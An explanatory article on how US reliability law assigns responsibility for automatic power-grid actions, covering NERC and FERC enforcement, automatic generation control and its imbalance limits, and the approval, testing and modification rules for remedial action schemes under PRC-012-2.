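# Who answers for automatic grid actions that no operator approved

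## How responsibility for the North American grid is assigned

When a major transmission line fails on the North American power grid, an automatic scheme may disconnect a power station a fraction of a second later, before the station's output can overload the remaining lines. Nobody in a control room approves this because there is no time. The scheme may also disconnect the wrong station, or act when no line has failed. Somebody then has to answer for the action, which can mean explaining and correcting it, paying a penalty to a regulator if it involved a broken rule, or paying damages to the people it harmed. US law treats these responsibilities separately, and they do not always fall on the same party. The first two fall mostly on companies, and hardly ever on the person who was on shift.

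Engineers call a scheme like this one a remedial action scheme (RAS). It detects grid conditions that its designers specified in advance and takes the actions they specified for those conditions, such as tripping (disconnecting) generators or customers.

Automatic generation control (AGC) is a central system that adjusts generators' output every few seconds to correct an area's imbalance between supply and demand. It uses the area control error (ACE), the imbalance in megawatts, calculated from the area's power exchanges with its neighbours and the grid's frequency.

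Automatic dispatch is slower. Software calculates an output target for each generator, usually every five minutes, and sends out the targets without a person approving each one. It looks for the cheapest mix of generation that meets demand without overloading any line.

System operators, the staff on shift in a control room, are the people closest to these systems. They hold certificates from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards, and regulators have very rarely penalised individual operators. An operator can often override an automatic system or take it out of service, but learns of many of its actions only after they happen. Engineers made the decisions that shaped those actions earlier. Some designed the scheme, some chose the settings at which it trips, and some ran computer studies of how the rest of the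 grid would respond. They may have worked for different companies, years apart.

Any of several parties could be at fault for a wrong disconnection, and reliability law mostly does not address which one is. It places duties on companies and public bodies, even when those duties concern what an operator may do. *Mandatory Reliability Standards and FERC Enforcement Procedures* (Wiseman and Sullivan, 2014) lists among that year's enforcement priorities a requirement that operating staff have the latitude to act in real time to keep the grid stable. If an operator lacked that latitude, the employer had broken the rule.

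### From voluntary rules to Section 215

The grid's operating rules were voluntary for more than forty years. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces them to 1962, when utilities formed a committee to write operating guides for their linked networks. NERC's predecessor was formed in 1968, after the northeastern blackout of 1965. Compliance depended on peer pressure and on each utility's interest in its neighbours not failing. By 1998, a NERC panel and a US Energy Department task force had both concluded that the rules had to become mandatory. The task force's reason was that the electricity industry was opening to competition. Several bills followed, but Congress passed none of them.

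On 14 August 2003, a handful of power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and tripped. Failures spread through the network and left some 50 million people in the US and Canada without power, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to the blackout. The standards were voluntary, so NERC could not fine anyone for violating them.

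Two years later Congress added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act. It covers "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system". The statute defines that system as the facilities and control systems needed to run an interconnected transmission network, plus the energy from generators needed to keep the network reliable. The definition excludes local distribution. The statute therefore treats a remedial action scheme on the transmission network as part of the system and places the duty to comply on the system's users, owners and operators.

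The statute left the detail to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which until then had mainly regulated energy markets. In 2006 FERC chose NERC as the single organisation that would write and enforce standards under its supervision. A NERC standard binds US companies only once FERC has approved it. In Order No. 693, issued in 2007, FERC reviewed 107 proposed standards and approved 83, which became enforceable on 18 June 2007. By that date, according to Wiseman and Sullivan, NERC already had more than 5,000 potential violations to process, because companies had rushed to report themselves in the hope of avoiding enforcement. FERC's jurisdiction stops at the border, and Canadian authorities recognise NERC under their own arrangements.

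### Registration by function

Section 215 does not define who counts as a "user" of the grid. FERC offered some general guidance but relied on a list instead of writing a definition. It reasoned in Order No. 693 that any definition would be either too broad to help or too narrow to cover everyone it should.

NERC keeps a list of registered entities, which are organisations that meet its criteria for a particular function, such as owning transmission lines or operating generators. The criteria include size thresholds for some functions. To find out which reliability standards it must follow, an entity checks each standard's applicability section, which lists the functions covered. For transmission, the standards generally apply to equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. A catch-all clause also lets NERC register anyone it reasonably considers material to the grid's reliability, regardless of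 the thresholds.

Companies can contest a registration, first within NERC and then at FERC, though First and Faugust count only about 35 appeals since 2007. For most of its history, the list of registered companies had between 1,200 and 1,400 names. It grew past 1,800 as NERC added owners and operators of wind and solar plants. NERC (2026) has also proposed registering the owners and operators of large computing facilities.

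A balancing authority routinely uses AGC to keep generation, demand and exchanges with neighbours in balance within its area. A reliability coordinator has the widest real-time view of the grid and also approves remedial action schemes (RAS). A planning coordinator studies the future grid and re-evaluates those schemes at least every five years. The schemes belong to transmission owners, generator owners or distribution providers (companies that deliver power to customers), and an owner of all or part of a scheme is also called a RAS-entity.

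One organisation can hold several registrations at once. The Southwestern Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power and runs high-voltage lines, held seven when it fought a penalty before FERC: balancing authority, transmission owner, transmission operator, transmission planner, transmission service provider, resource planner and "purchasing-selling entity" (roughly, a power trader). FERC's *Order on Review of Notice of Penalty* (2012) ties the two standards at issue to the agency's roles as balancing authority and transmission operator. Similarly, a company that runs AGC and owns part of a remedial action scheme has duties for the state of its area as a balancing authority and for the scheme as an owner.

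Two organisations can also share a single function, which NERC calls a coordinated functional registration. They sign a written agreement that sets out which requirements each will meet, and each is fully responsible for its own. For example, a regional grid operator might take the requirements on monitoring the network, and a local utility those on switching equipment.

ReliabilityFirst is one of the six regional entities that enforce the standards on NERC's behalf. Its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) reminds companies to report changes in ownership or corporate structure. A company that fails to report a change is still subject to the standards and the penalties.

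A balancing authority has the same duties whether a person or a program moves the generators. This makes it hard for a company to blame its automatic generation control (AGC) when something goes wrong.

### From a suspected breach to a penalty

Wiseman and Sullivan list seven ways a case can start. The company may report itself or disclose a violation in a required self-certification. The regional entity may find the violation through an audit, a spot check, a periodic report, a complaint or an investigation. ReliabilityFirst tells companies to report any new violation immediately through an online system. As of 2014, balancing authorities, reliability coordinators and transmission operators were audited every three years, and most others every six. NERC later proposed dropping the fixed minimum audit frequency for those three functions, but FERC refused in 2022.

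Staff at the regional entity then ask the company for the facts, judge how much risk the breach posed to the grid, and review what the company has done to correct it. What happens next depends largely on the risk. For a minimal-risk breach, the company fixes the problem and the regional entity records a "compliance exception", with no penalty. The regional entity often handles moderate-risk breaches through "find, fix, track and report", which also carries no penalty, though the breach stays on the company's record and can count against it later. Most findings are minor. Ward reports in *MRO Achieves Record Efficiency in Noncompliance Processing; Realignment Set for 2026* that the majority at the Midwest's regional entity are low or minimal risk.

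These lighter tracks grew out of an early system that put every breach through the full enforcement process. In one case, a small company had failed to keep a record of its local FBI office for reporting sabotage. The paperwork ran to more than 40 pages and took 21.5 months. FERC has since let NERC shorten the process considerably, but it has repeatedly rejected proposals to stop publishing or reporting minor cases.

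More serious breaches, and some lesser ones that do not suit the lighter tracks, end in a notice of penalty. The company usually settles first. It agrees with the regional entity on the facts and the risk, sometimes without admitting or denying them, and accepts any penalty. First and Faugust write that no more than about ten cases have been contested. NERC must approve the outcome and file the notice with FERC. The company then has thirty days to apply for a review, and FERC can start one itself in that time. If neither does, the penalty takes effect automatically.

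The Southwestern Power Administration reported breaches of cybersecurity standards in July 2009, and a spot check that November found more. The regional entity confirmed the violations in January 2011 and proposed a penalty of $19,500, after weighing an earlier breach against the agency's cooperation. NERC filed the penalty notice that July. The agency had already corrected the breaches and accepted the facts and the amount, but it argued that NERC had no power to fine part of the federal government. FERC ruled against the agency in July 2012.

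FERC can also bypass this chain and act against a company directly. By 2014 it had done so only a few times, and every case had ended in a settlement. Its penalties were on average much higher than those from NERC and the regional entities.

The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation, per day. FERC raised it from $1,544,521 in January 2025, and eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, the online text of the federal regulation, still listed that figure in August 2026. Few companies pay close to that much. Section 215 requires a penalty to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take into account the violator's efforts to fix it. When NERC cleared a backlog of 564 older and fairly minor violations in 2009, 541 carried no money penalty, and the other 23 totaled $91,000.

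Few reported breaches of NERC standards concern automatic actions that went wrong. Five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 reported breaches in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025*. The operations and planning standard with the most reported breaches had 89. It covers the maintenance and testing of protection systems, the relays and related equipment that automatically disconnect faulty parts of the grid, so even there the usual allegation is a missed test rather than an incorrect disconnection.

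A company violates a standard when it fails to do or achieve something the standard requires, such as a test, whether or not an outage follows. An automatic disconnection is not a violation in itself, even if it blacks out a city.

### Correction, penalty and damages

A company or agency may have to correct a breach without paying a penalty. Compliance exceptions are designed to work this way. Two cases against divisions of the US Army Corps of Engineers had the same result. The Corps argued that federal agencies did not have to obey the standards, but FERC rejected the argument and the Corps had to correct its breaches. NERC had not sought a fine in those cases. It did seek one in the Southwestern case, and FERC allowed it, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2014. Federal agencies on the registry must therefore explain and correct their breaches like anyone else, but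 they do not pay fines.

Section 215 does not entitle a factory owner to compensation for a day's lost production. The owner must seek damages under state law, a contract, or the utility's tariff (the published terms on which it provides service). The owner must show harm and, usually, some degree of fault. A regulator's finding that the utility broke a standard is not conclusive by itself.

Penalties are also far smaller than the losses from a major blackout. A company fined the current maximum for each of a hundred violations on a single day would pay about $158 million, while the 2003 blackout cost about $10 billion. A penalty does not compensate the people who lost power.

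## Automatic generation control: answering for the result

AGC issues too many instructions for regulators to review one by one, so regulators check the imbalance left in the area after AGC has acted. The balancing authority must correct that imbalance and be able to account for it from its records. It may also have to pay a penalty if the imbalance stays too large for too long.

A poor demand forecast, an operator's mistake and a fault in the AGC software count the same if they leave the area equally short of power. The cause can still matter when the regional entity assesses the breach.

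### Calculating the imbalance

Part of ACE comes from an area's exchanges with its neighbours. If the area exports less than it scheduled, its neighbours are supplying the shortfall. The other part comes from frequency, which should be 60 hertz (Hz). Frequency falls when generation is less than demand across an interconnection, a group of areas whose generators run in step. As it falls, many generators automatically raise their output, so an area can export more than it scheduled. If AGC responded only to exports, it would treat this help as an error and cancel it.

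Each balancing authority therefore has a frequency bias setting, a negative number that represents the help its area should give when frequency moves. NERC (2016), in a petition to FERC, sets out the calculation:

ACE = (NIA − NIS) − 10B × (FA − FS) − IME

NIA and NIS are the actual and scheduled net interchange (exports minus imports) in megawatts. FA and FS are the actual and scheduled frequency. B is the bias in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. IME corrects for known meter errors and is normally zero.

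For example, an area with a bias of −50 MW per 0.1 Hz might be exporting 20 MW less than scheduled. At 59.98 Hz, frequency is 0.02 Hz low, and the area should be exporting 10 MW more than scheduled. Its ACE is −20 − 10 = −30 MW. At 59.95 Hz, it should be exporting 25 MW more than scheduled, so the same 20 MW shortfall produces an ACE of −45 MW. AGC responds to a negative ACE by raising generation.

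FERC (2024) approved a revised definition of Reporting ACE, which took effect on 1 July 2025. A draft of the revision, NERC's *Project 2022-01 Reporting ACE Definition and Associated Terms* (2024), adds a term for managing the accumulated differences between actual and scheduled exchanges. The term applies only if an interconnection has an agreed procedure for managing these differences, as the Western Interconnection already did.

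### The yearly score and the 30-minute limit

The reliability standard BAL-001 sets two limits on ACE. The version in force, BAL-001-2, dates from 2013, and FERC approved it in 2015. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists no replacement for BAL-001 among the standards due to take effect through 2029.

One limit is a yearly score, Control Performance Standard 1 (CPS1). Under NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, the text of BAL-001-2, the authority starts from one-minute averages. For each minute it divides its ACE by −10B and multiplies the result by the frequency error. The product is positive when the area is making the frequency error worse, for example by running short while frequency is low. It is negative when the area is helping. The authority averages these products over twelve months and divides by the square of a target, which is 0.018 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection.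 This gives a compliance factor, CF, and the score follows from it:

CPS1 = (2 − CF) × 100%

The score for the preceding twelve months must be at least 100%, and the authority must check it every month. An area in perfect balance would score 200%. In the example, a minute at 59.98 Hz has a factor of (−30 ÷ 500) × (−0.02) ÷ 0.018², or about 3.7, giving a score of −170%. A minute at 59.95 Hz scores about −1,190%. Neither minute is a violation, because compliance depends only on the twelve-month average.

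The Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL) covers much shorter periods. An authority breaks it when its one-minute average ACE is beyond the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. The limit itself moves with frequency. When frequency is low, the formula is:

BAAL = −10B × (FTL − FS) × (FTL − FS) ÷ (FA − FS)

FTL is a trigger frequency set below the scheduled frequency by three times the target. In the Eastern Interconnection, that is 60 − 0.054 = 59.946 Hz. For the area in the example, the first two factors multiply to 500 × (−0.054) = −27 MW. At 59.98 Hz, the remaining fraction is −0.054 ÷ −0.02 = 2.7, so the limit is −72.9 MW. At 59.95 Hz, the fraction is 1.08 and the limit shrinks to −29.2 MW.

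| Frequency | ACE | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.98 Hz | −30 MW | −72.9 MW | Inside the limit |
| 59.95 Hz | −45 MW | −29.2 MW | Outside, so the 30-minute clock starts |

If exports stay 20 MW below schedule, the area crosses its limit when frequency drops below about 59.962 Hz, which starts the clock. If frequency is at 59.95 Hz, the area can stop the clock by raising its output by 16 MW. The clock also stops if frequency recovers, even if only other areas acted to restore it.

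An area can therefore go from compliant to non-compliant without any change in its own exports. The formula allows each authority a large imbalance when frequency is close to 60 Hz and a very small one when it is not, because a shortfall does more harm when the whole interconnection is already short.

NERC grades a breach by how long the excursion lasts, from "lower" for up to 45 minutes to "severe" for more than 75 minutes, with two grades in between. The authority must keep the underlying data for the current year and the previous three, at the rate at which it calculates ACE. An auditor can recalculate the results from those records without working out what AGC was doing at the time.

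### From rules for the controller to rules for the data

The standards used to regulate AGC much more directly. NERC's *Automatic Generation Control* (2005), known as BAL-005-0, had 17 requirements. A balancing authority had to keep enough reserve generation under AGC's control to meet the performance standard. It had to run AGC continuously unless doing so would harm the interconnection, and adjust generation manually if AGC stopped working. It had to provide backup power for AGC and test the backup supply periodically. But the sections on how to measure compliance and how to grade a breach both read "not specified".

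The replacement, BAL-005-1, has seven requirements, all for balancing authorities. NERC's *Balancing Authority Control*, the text of the standard, covers the data used to calculate ACE, and none of its requirements obliges an authority to run AGC. An authority must design its system to collect the data at least every six seconds. The system that calculates ACE must be available for 99.5% of each calendar year. If the authority cannot calculate ACE for more than 30 consecutive minutes, it must notify its reliability coordinator within 45 minutes of when the problem began.

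The frequency meters must meet a stricter availability target of 99.95% and be accurate to 0.001 Hz. System operators must be able to see flags that mark missing or invalid data. The authority also needs a process for finding and correcting data errors, and it must use the same source as its neighbour for data on the power flowing between them.

These rules are necessary because the limits on ACE depend on good measurements. If less than half of the frequency data for a minute is valid, that minute does not count towards BAAL and the 30-minute clock resets. Without a separate rule on availability, a company could escape a violation because its meter was broken.

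NERC also changed its definition of AGC from "equipment" that adjusts generation from a central location to a "process" for adjusting demand or resources to help keep ACE within the required bounds. A balancing authority can now use batteries or customers' demand as readily as power stations, and it can choose its own control method.

In its petition, NERC called the old duties on reserves, continuous operation and backup power redundant or ineffective. The reserve duty had already ended in January 2014. FERC approved the retirement of the rest in Order No. 836, published as FERC's *Balancing Authority Control, Inadvertent Interchange, and Facility Interconnection Reliability Standards* (2017). The order mentions the duty to run AGC continuously only in a footnote quoting NERC. Almost all of the debate was about backup power.

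FERC had doubts about dropping the backup power requirement. Backup power lets a control centre keep working through an outage without moving staff to a second site. Another standard required companies to plan for losing their main control centre, but the commenters who addressed the point agreed that it did not require backup power at either site. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Northwest, said it knew of no other enforceable requirement to have backup power for frequency meters.

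NERC replied that backup power was only one of a control centre's needs. A company with a working generator could still lose its communications or software. The new availability targets covered the whole system, with no exceptions, and trade associations for the utilities argued that nobody could meet them without backup power. Jonathan Appelbaum, who commented as an individual, disagreed and pointed to a violent windstorm in June 2012, when communications in Virginia failed partly because backup power did not work. Appelbaum warned that companies could exploit vague requirements to avoid paying for enough backup power.

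FERC asked for evidence, and NERC surveyed nine organisations. All nine had backup power at their main and backup control centres, and most ran monthly tests. Several had installed it before the standards became mandatory and said they would keep it regardless. FERC concluded that the performance duties would ensure AGC kept operating when normal power failed, but said it might revisit the question if companies' practices worsened.

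The survey is decent evidence that companies would not remove their generators. The argument about performance targets is weaker. An availability of 99.5% still allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year, all of which could come in one storm. The target also applies to the calculation of ACE, while the old rule applied to AGC itself. A company can calculate ACE with AGC switched off. In that case, the company's reason to keep generation and demand in balance, by whatever means it has, comes from BAL-001.

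### When AGC sends the wrong instructions

Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a case in which AGC did act on bad data. Hatch works at PJM, a large US grid operator, and was summarising a lesson NERC published that September about an unnamed company. Every quarter, the company updated the grid model in its control software. After one update, its ACE moved well outside the expected range. An error in translating the model had caused AGC to send its generators invalid output targets. The later fix dealt with targets of zero megawatts.

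The system operators had to deal with the immediate problem. They told neighbouring areas what was happening, cut power to pumps, and made group calls directing generators to raise their output. The company went back to its old model while it looked for the cause. Once it found the error, it wrote instructions for handling the zero targets and fixed AGC to work with the new model.

Moving the model across involved three pieces of software: one vendor's tool for handling the model, a tool the company had built itself, and a second vendor's control system. Which of them was at fault might matter a great deal in a contract dispute, but it would make no difference under BAL-001, because the balancing authority answers for the area's ACE and the vendors have no duty under that standard. Hatch does not report a violation or a penalty.

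The case also shows the gap that the rewrite left. Neither BAL-005-1 nor BAL-001 requires a company to test a new model before loading it into AGC. BAL-005-1 does require a process for correcting errors in the data used to calculate ACE, but here the error was in the outgoing instructions, and the ACE reading revealed it. The published lessons recommend that companies compare the old and new databases field by field and run the new model in a full test environment first. A company that ignores this sensible advice breaks neither standard unless its results get bad enough.

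In an earlier case, AGC stopped altogether. On 10 December 2019, according to NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020), a company was installing its weekly AGC software update when a critical task failed at one of its two control centres. The same task failed at the other centre four minutes later. The cause was one modified line of code. Until the company fixed the problem, it could not set generation schedules and its software could not calculate ACE.

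The two centres were fully redundant, but both received the same code, so the redundancy did not help. Backup power would not have helped either. This supports NERC's argument that a rule about one component can miss the failure that happens. An availability target counts an outage like this one whatever the cause, but only afterwards, and it does nothing to make anyone check the line of code.

### Why the result is a fair test, and what it misses

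Judging a company by its results suits AGC unusually well. Nearly all of the 525,600 minutes in a year produce a usable measurement. Most errors are small, and AGC corrects them within seconds or minutes. When it does not, operators can step in, as they did after the faulty model update. A badly tuned controller will lower the CPS1 score long before it causes a blackout, so the company can fix it first.

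The measurements are also hard to falsify. Neighbouring authorities share the same data for the lines between them, and every part of an interconnection belongs to exactly one area. If one area is exporting 20 MW less than scheduled, the others must together be importing 20 MW less or exporting 20 MW more. Regulators can therefore tell whether a company is balancing its area without understanding its AGC software, and the test stays the same if the company replaces that software.

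The company could, however, have a rare, large failure and still pass both tests comfortably. Suppose a fault took the example area's ACE to −500 MW, about 17 times its limit, for 25 minutes with frequency at 59.95 Hz. The fault would lower the yearly CPS1 score by only about 0.7 percentage points, and it would not violate BAAL because it ended within 30 minutes.

Another standard, BAL-002, requires companies to restore ACE after certain sudden losses, including when a generator trips or when imports stop because a line fails. Its definition of these losses does not obviously cover generators that are still connected but following wrong instructions.

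The limit also allows large imbalances when frequency is normal. At 59.999 Hz, the limit for the example area is −1,458 MW, and at exactly 60 Hz there is no limit. The power that makes up such a shortfall still has to travel over transmission lines. When FERC approved BAL-001-2, it ordered NERC to analyse two years of data on whether the new limit was allowing swings in ACE that could push the network past its operating limits.

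The test is still a reasonable one for AGC, because AGC regularly produces small errors that regulators can judge. It would be a poor test for equipment that might act once in several years and disconnect a power station when it does. The standards require remedial action schemes to be approved before use.

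## Remedial action schemes: answering for an approved design

Suppose a power station has two 400 MW generators and sends its output to a city over two transmission lines, each of which can carry 500 MW. With both lines working, the station can run at 800 MW. If one line fails, all 800 MW shifts to the other, which may overheat and trip too. The owner could avoid this by limiting output to 500 MW, or somebody could build another line. A cheaper option is a controller that monitors both lines and trips one generator a few seconds after either line fails, leaving the remaining line to carry 400 MW.

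This controller is a remedial action scheme. Such a scheme can trip generators or customers, adjust a generator's output, or reconfigure the network. NERC's glossary, quoted in FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), limits the term to schemes that respond to "predetermined" conditions. This matters for responsibility because somebody else can check the engineers' decisions before the scheme acts.

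The reliability standard PRC-012-2 makes that check compulsory. FERC approved it in September 2017, in Order No. 837, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. NERC had asked for three years' lead time in its *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* (2015) because companies would have to set up a new way of working together. The standard is still in force. Coyne gives its compliance dates in the August 2026 update and lists no successor among the standards due to take effect through 2029.

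NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, the text of the standard, contains nine requirements:

| Requirement | Who must act | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | RAS-entity (owner) | Submit the design, or the case for retiring the scheme | Before service, functional modification or retirement |
| R2 | Reliability coordinator | Review it and reply in writing | Four months, or an agreed schedule |
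| R3 | RAS-entity | Resolve every issue and obtain approval | Before service, functional modification or retirement |
| R4 | Planning coordinator | Re-evaluate the scheme | Every five years |
| R5 | RAS-entity | Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate | 120 days, or an agreed schedule |
| R6 | RAS-entity | Submit a corrective action plan | Six months after learning of or reporting a deficiency |
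| R7 | RAS-entity | Carry out the plan and report changes and completion | The plan's own timetable |
| R8 | RAS-entity | Test the scheme | Every six years, or twelve if it has limited impact |
| R9 | Reliability coordinator | Update a database of schemes | Every twelve months |

### Approval before service

The owner of the power station's scheme first sends the reliability coordinator a description of it. This includes maps and drawings, the conditions the scheme will detect, its settings and equipment, the method for testing it, and a summary of the studies behind the design. Here the studies would show that tripping one generator brings the flow on the surviving line within its limit. They would also justify the arming level, the point at which the scheme becomes ready to act. One line can carry up to 500 MW, so the scheme needs to arm only when the combined flow on the two lines exceeds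 500 MW.

The coordinator checks that the logic connects the right actions to the right events, that the timing is suitable, and that the scheme will not interfere with other automatic equipment. NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes Question & Answer Document* (2015) notes, for example, that a scheme that relieves overloads may need to wait a few seconds while ordinary protective relays detect and clear a fault. Many lines also reconnect automatically after a brief fault, so a scheme that acted too early could trip a generator unnecessarily.

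If the coordinator finds a problem, the owner must resolve it to the coordinator's satisfaction before putting the scheme into service. The standard sets no deadline because the owner is the one waiting. When a scheme crosses the boundary between two coordinators' areas, both must approve it.

The Bonneville Power Administration told FERC that four months was far too long for the coordinator's review, because reviews in the West took two weeks and the longer period would delay its projects. FERC kept the four months so that one period would apply across the continent, but noted that the parties could agree on a different schedule.

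### Why the coordinator keeps the responsibility

An owner may install a scheme to save money, while much of the risk falls on other companies' equipment and customers. NERC wanted a reviewer with no stake in the scheme. It chose the reliability coordinator because that organization has a wide view of the grid and is less likely than a planning coordinator to have business ties with the owner. There were also far fewer reliability coordinators, with 16 in North America in 2015 compared with about 80 planning coordinators.

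Engineers do the reviewing, and NERC recommends a panel with expertise in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. A coordinator that lacks some of this expertise can ask a planning coordinator or a regional technical group for help, but the helpers have no vote and the coordinator remains responsible for the review.

The coordinator has to keep the duty to review because a panel of borrowed engineers is not a registered entity, so a regional entity could not penalise it for a late review. If the duty passed to whoever helped, a coordinator could escape it by asking for help. NERC's drafting team wrote that reliability standards "require accountability" and must therefore apply to specific users, owners and operators of the grid.

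Owners are in the same position. They can ask their transmission planner to help with a corrective plan, but they still have to submit it on time. FERC's order mentions engineers only in its cost estimate, at $64.29 an hour. It estimates 24 hours of engineering time for an owner's submission and 16 for a coordinator's review. These averages come from a paperwork estimate and are a poor guide to complicated schemes, but 16 hours is not long to find a flaw that the designers missed.

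A scheme can have several owners. One company might own the controller and another the switch that disconnects the generator. In an early draft of the standard, the owners would have chosen one RAS-entity from among themselves to deal with the coordinator for all of them. In the final version, every owner is a RAS-entity. The owners can submit one joint design or analysis, but each must be able to prove that it took part.

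Before PRC-012-2, eight regional organisations were responsible for reviewing schemes. NERC had proposed national standards for the review, a database and a five-year assessment, but these required each region to write its own procedures, and NERC had not filed any of those procedures. In 2007 FERC called the proposed standards "fill-in-the-blank" and neither approved nor rejected them, so they were unenforceable. The enforceable standards required owners to keep records of their schemes, including evidence of review, and to analyse and correct misoperations. An owner could therefore break a rule by failing to document a review, but no enforceable standard governed how anyone carried out the review.

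Order No. 837 closed that gap by assigning each task to a type of registered entity. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central US, opposed the new standard because it expected duplicated work and difficult oversight where schemes crossed boundaries. But it agreed that reliability and planning coordinators were the right reviewers. FERC told MISO to pursue any improvements through NERC's usual process.

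### Unwanted trips and failed parts

A faulty sensor might report that a line has failed when both lines are working, and the scheme would then trip a 400 MW generator unnecessarily. Before approval, the owner must show that if any single component malfunctions and sets off the scheme, the grid will remain stable, outages will not cascade, and equipment will stay within its ratings and voltages within their limits.

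A scheme can also fail to act when it should. For example, if a line fails and the relay that should detect the failure is broken, 800 MW could flow down another line built for 500 MW. The owner must show that no single component failure in the scheme would stop the grid from meeting the performance requirements that a separate planning standard, TPL-001, sets for the event the scheme covers.

NERC accepts several ways to handle a failed component. The owner can duplicate components, add an automatic backup, or rely on operators if the equipment can withstand the overload long enough for them to act. The owner can also design the scheme to trip more than necessary. For example, a scheme that must disconnect 300 MW of demand could control four blocks of 100 MW, so that it still disconnects enough if one block fails to trip. The owner must then show that losing all 400 MW would do no harm.

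Protecting against one kind of error can make the other more likely. If the owner adds a second relay and lets either one trip the generator, the scheme still works when one relay is dead, but now two relays could trip the generator by mistake. A common solution is voting, in which the scheme uses three relays and acts only when at least two agree, so a single faulty relay can neither block a trip nor cause one.

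Duplicate controllers are less useful if both contain the same programming mistake, as in the AGC failure of 2019. A remedial action scheme relies on the coordinator's review of the logic and the owner's functional tests to catch such a mistake. In a test, the owner runs the scheme with its in-service settings and logic, feeds it known grid conditions, and checks that it takes the right action on time. The owner can test the scheme in segments, and a correct operation during a real event counts as a test of the segments that took part.

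Six years is a long time between tests for equipment that may hardly ever operate, and some regions used to test much more often. NERC describes the interval as a balance between the cost of testing and the risk of an undiscovered fault. According to Coyne, schemes without a limited-impact designation must first be tested by 1 January 2027, six years after the standard took effect.

### What "limited impact" excuses

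A reliability coordinator can designate a scheme as limited impact if neither an unwanted operation nor a failure to operate could cause or contribute to cascading outages, instability, voltage collapse or similar failures of the bulk grid. The scheme then does not have to pass the single-component tests, and its owner can wait twelve years between functional tests. NERC reasons that duplicate parts would make such a scheme more complicated without making the grid much safer.

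The power station's scheme might qualify. One of NERC's examples is a scheme that trips generation to relieve an overloaded line. The owner would have to show that the grid could withstand a sudden loss of 400 MW, and that if the scheme failed, the overload would not cause harm outside a local area identified by studies. Inside that area, the line could still exceed its rating. Another example is a scheme that disconnects customers to protect a contained area from voltage collapse. If it operated by mistake, people would lose power, but the bulk grid would not be in danger.

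The limited-impact designation does not excuse the owner from obtaining approval, analysing operations or correcting deficiencies. FERC also made clear that the designation does not relax TPL-001, which for certain events limits deliberate disconnection of customers to 75 MW, whether or not a limited-impact scheme disconnects them.

Older schemes in the West and the Northeast could receive the designation automatically if their regions had already put them in a similar category. The western category covered schemes whose failure to operate would not cause large losses, such as 300 MW of demand or 1,000 MW of generation, but its definition did not mention unwanted operation. A western scheme could therefore receive the designation without a check on the effects of unwanted operation, which the new definition also covers. The planning coordinator has to check both failure to operate and unwanted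 operation at the five-year evaluation, the first of which was due by 1 January 2026 for existing schemes.

Bonneville and ITC, a transmission company, asked for a definition of "limited impact" in NERC's glossary. FERC declined because schemes vary so much and no other standard uses the term. The reliability coordinator therefore has considerable discretion, but it must base its decisions on the owner's studies.

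### When the grid or the scheme changes

An approved design can become unsafe even if no one changes it. Suppose a scheme disconnects four neighbourhoods when a line fails, and demand in those neighbourhoods grows. If the scheme operates when it shouldn't, it will now disconnect more demand than the original studies assumed, and the sudden change could overload equipment elsewhere.

The planning coordinator's five-year evaluation is supposed to catch this. It covers whether the scheme still solves its original problem, whether it conflicts with other equipment, and how its errors would affect the wider grid. Nobody had studied the wider effects of errors in the San Onofre scheme before the 2011 Southwest blackout. The evaluation does not include a new hardware inspection, which NERC leaves to the original review and the functional tests. The planning coordinator sends the results to the owner,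 the reliability coordinator and any affected planners.

MISO wanted to require owners to renew each scheme every five years. FERC saw no reliability reason for this, since the evaluation already confirms the scheme, identifies changes to it or justifies its retirement, so approvals do not expire. If the evaluation finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a plan to correct it.

The owner needs a new approval if it makes a functional modification. This means changing any of the following:

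- the grid conditions the scheme monitors
- the actions it takes
- its hardware, beyond replacing a part with one that does the same job
- its logic, beyond correcting existing errors
- its level of redundancy.

To show which changes need a new approval, NERC gives the example of a scheme that arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW. If a study shows that it should arm at 450 MW, the owner can lower the setting without a new approval, provided nothing else changes. If a scheme disconnects customers at 1,000 amps, raising that trigger to 1,100 amps also needs no new approval.

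In NERC's other main example, which resembles that of the power station, a utility connects new customers partway along one of the two lines, leaving three lines to monitor. The loss of any of them may require a cut in generation, so the owner has to add inputs for the third line and change the logic that recognises which line has failed. This is a functional modification, even if the scheme still trips the same generator.

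An owner can replace an old relay with a microprocessor relay without approval if the new relay performs only the functions the old one did. The owner needs approval to add logic with the new relay. NERC's drafting team also said that a firmware upgrade was not a functional modification if the settings and custom logic stayed the same.

These rules sort changes by type, not by how much they affect the scheme's behaviour. Lowering the arming level to 450 MW arms the scheme more often but doesn't change its response to a failed line. But the text sets no limit on the size of such a change, so lowering the level to 100 MW would apparently be exempt too. Sorting by type is tolerable when an engineer can easily see what a setting does, but it offers little guidance on changes like retraining a model, which can alter many responses at once.

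### After an unwanted operation

Suppose a broken sensor causes the approved scheme to trip a generator on 1 March while both lines are working. The owner has until 29 June to help analyse what happened, unless it agrees another schedule with the reliability coordinator. The analysis must establish whether grid conditions properly triggered the scheme, and whether the scheme responded as designed, solved the problem it was meant to solve, and had any unintended effects.

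The broken sensor is a deficiency, so the owner must report it to the coordinator. If the owner reports it on 29 June, it has until the end of December, ten months after the trip, to submit a corrective action plan. It must then carry out the plan, but the standard sets no deadline for this. The owner can change its own timetable as long as it tells the coordinator.

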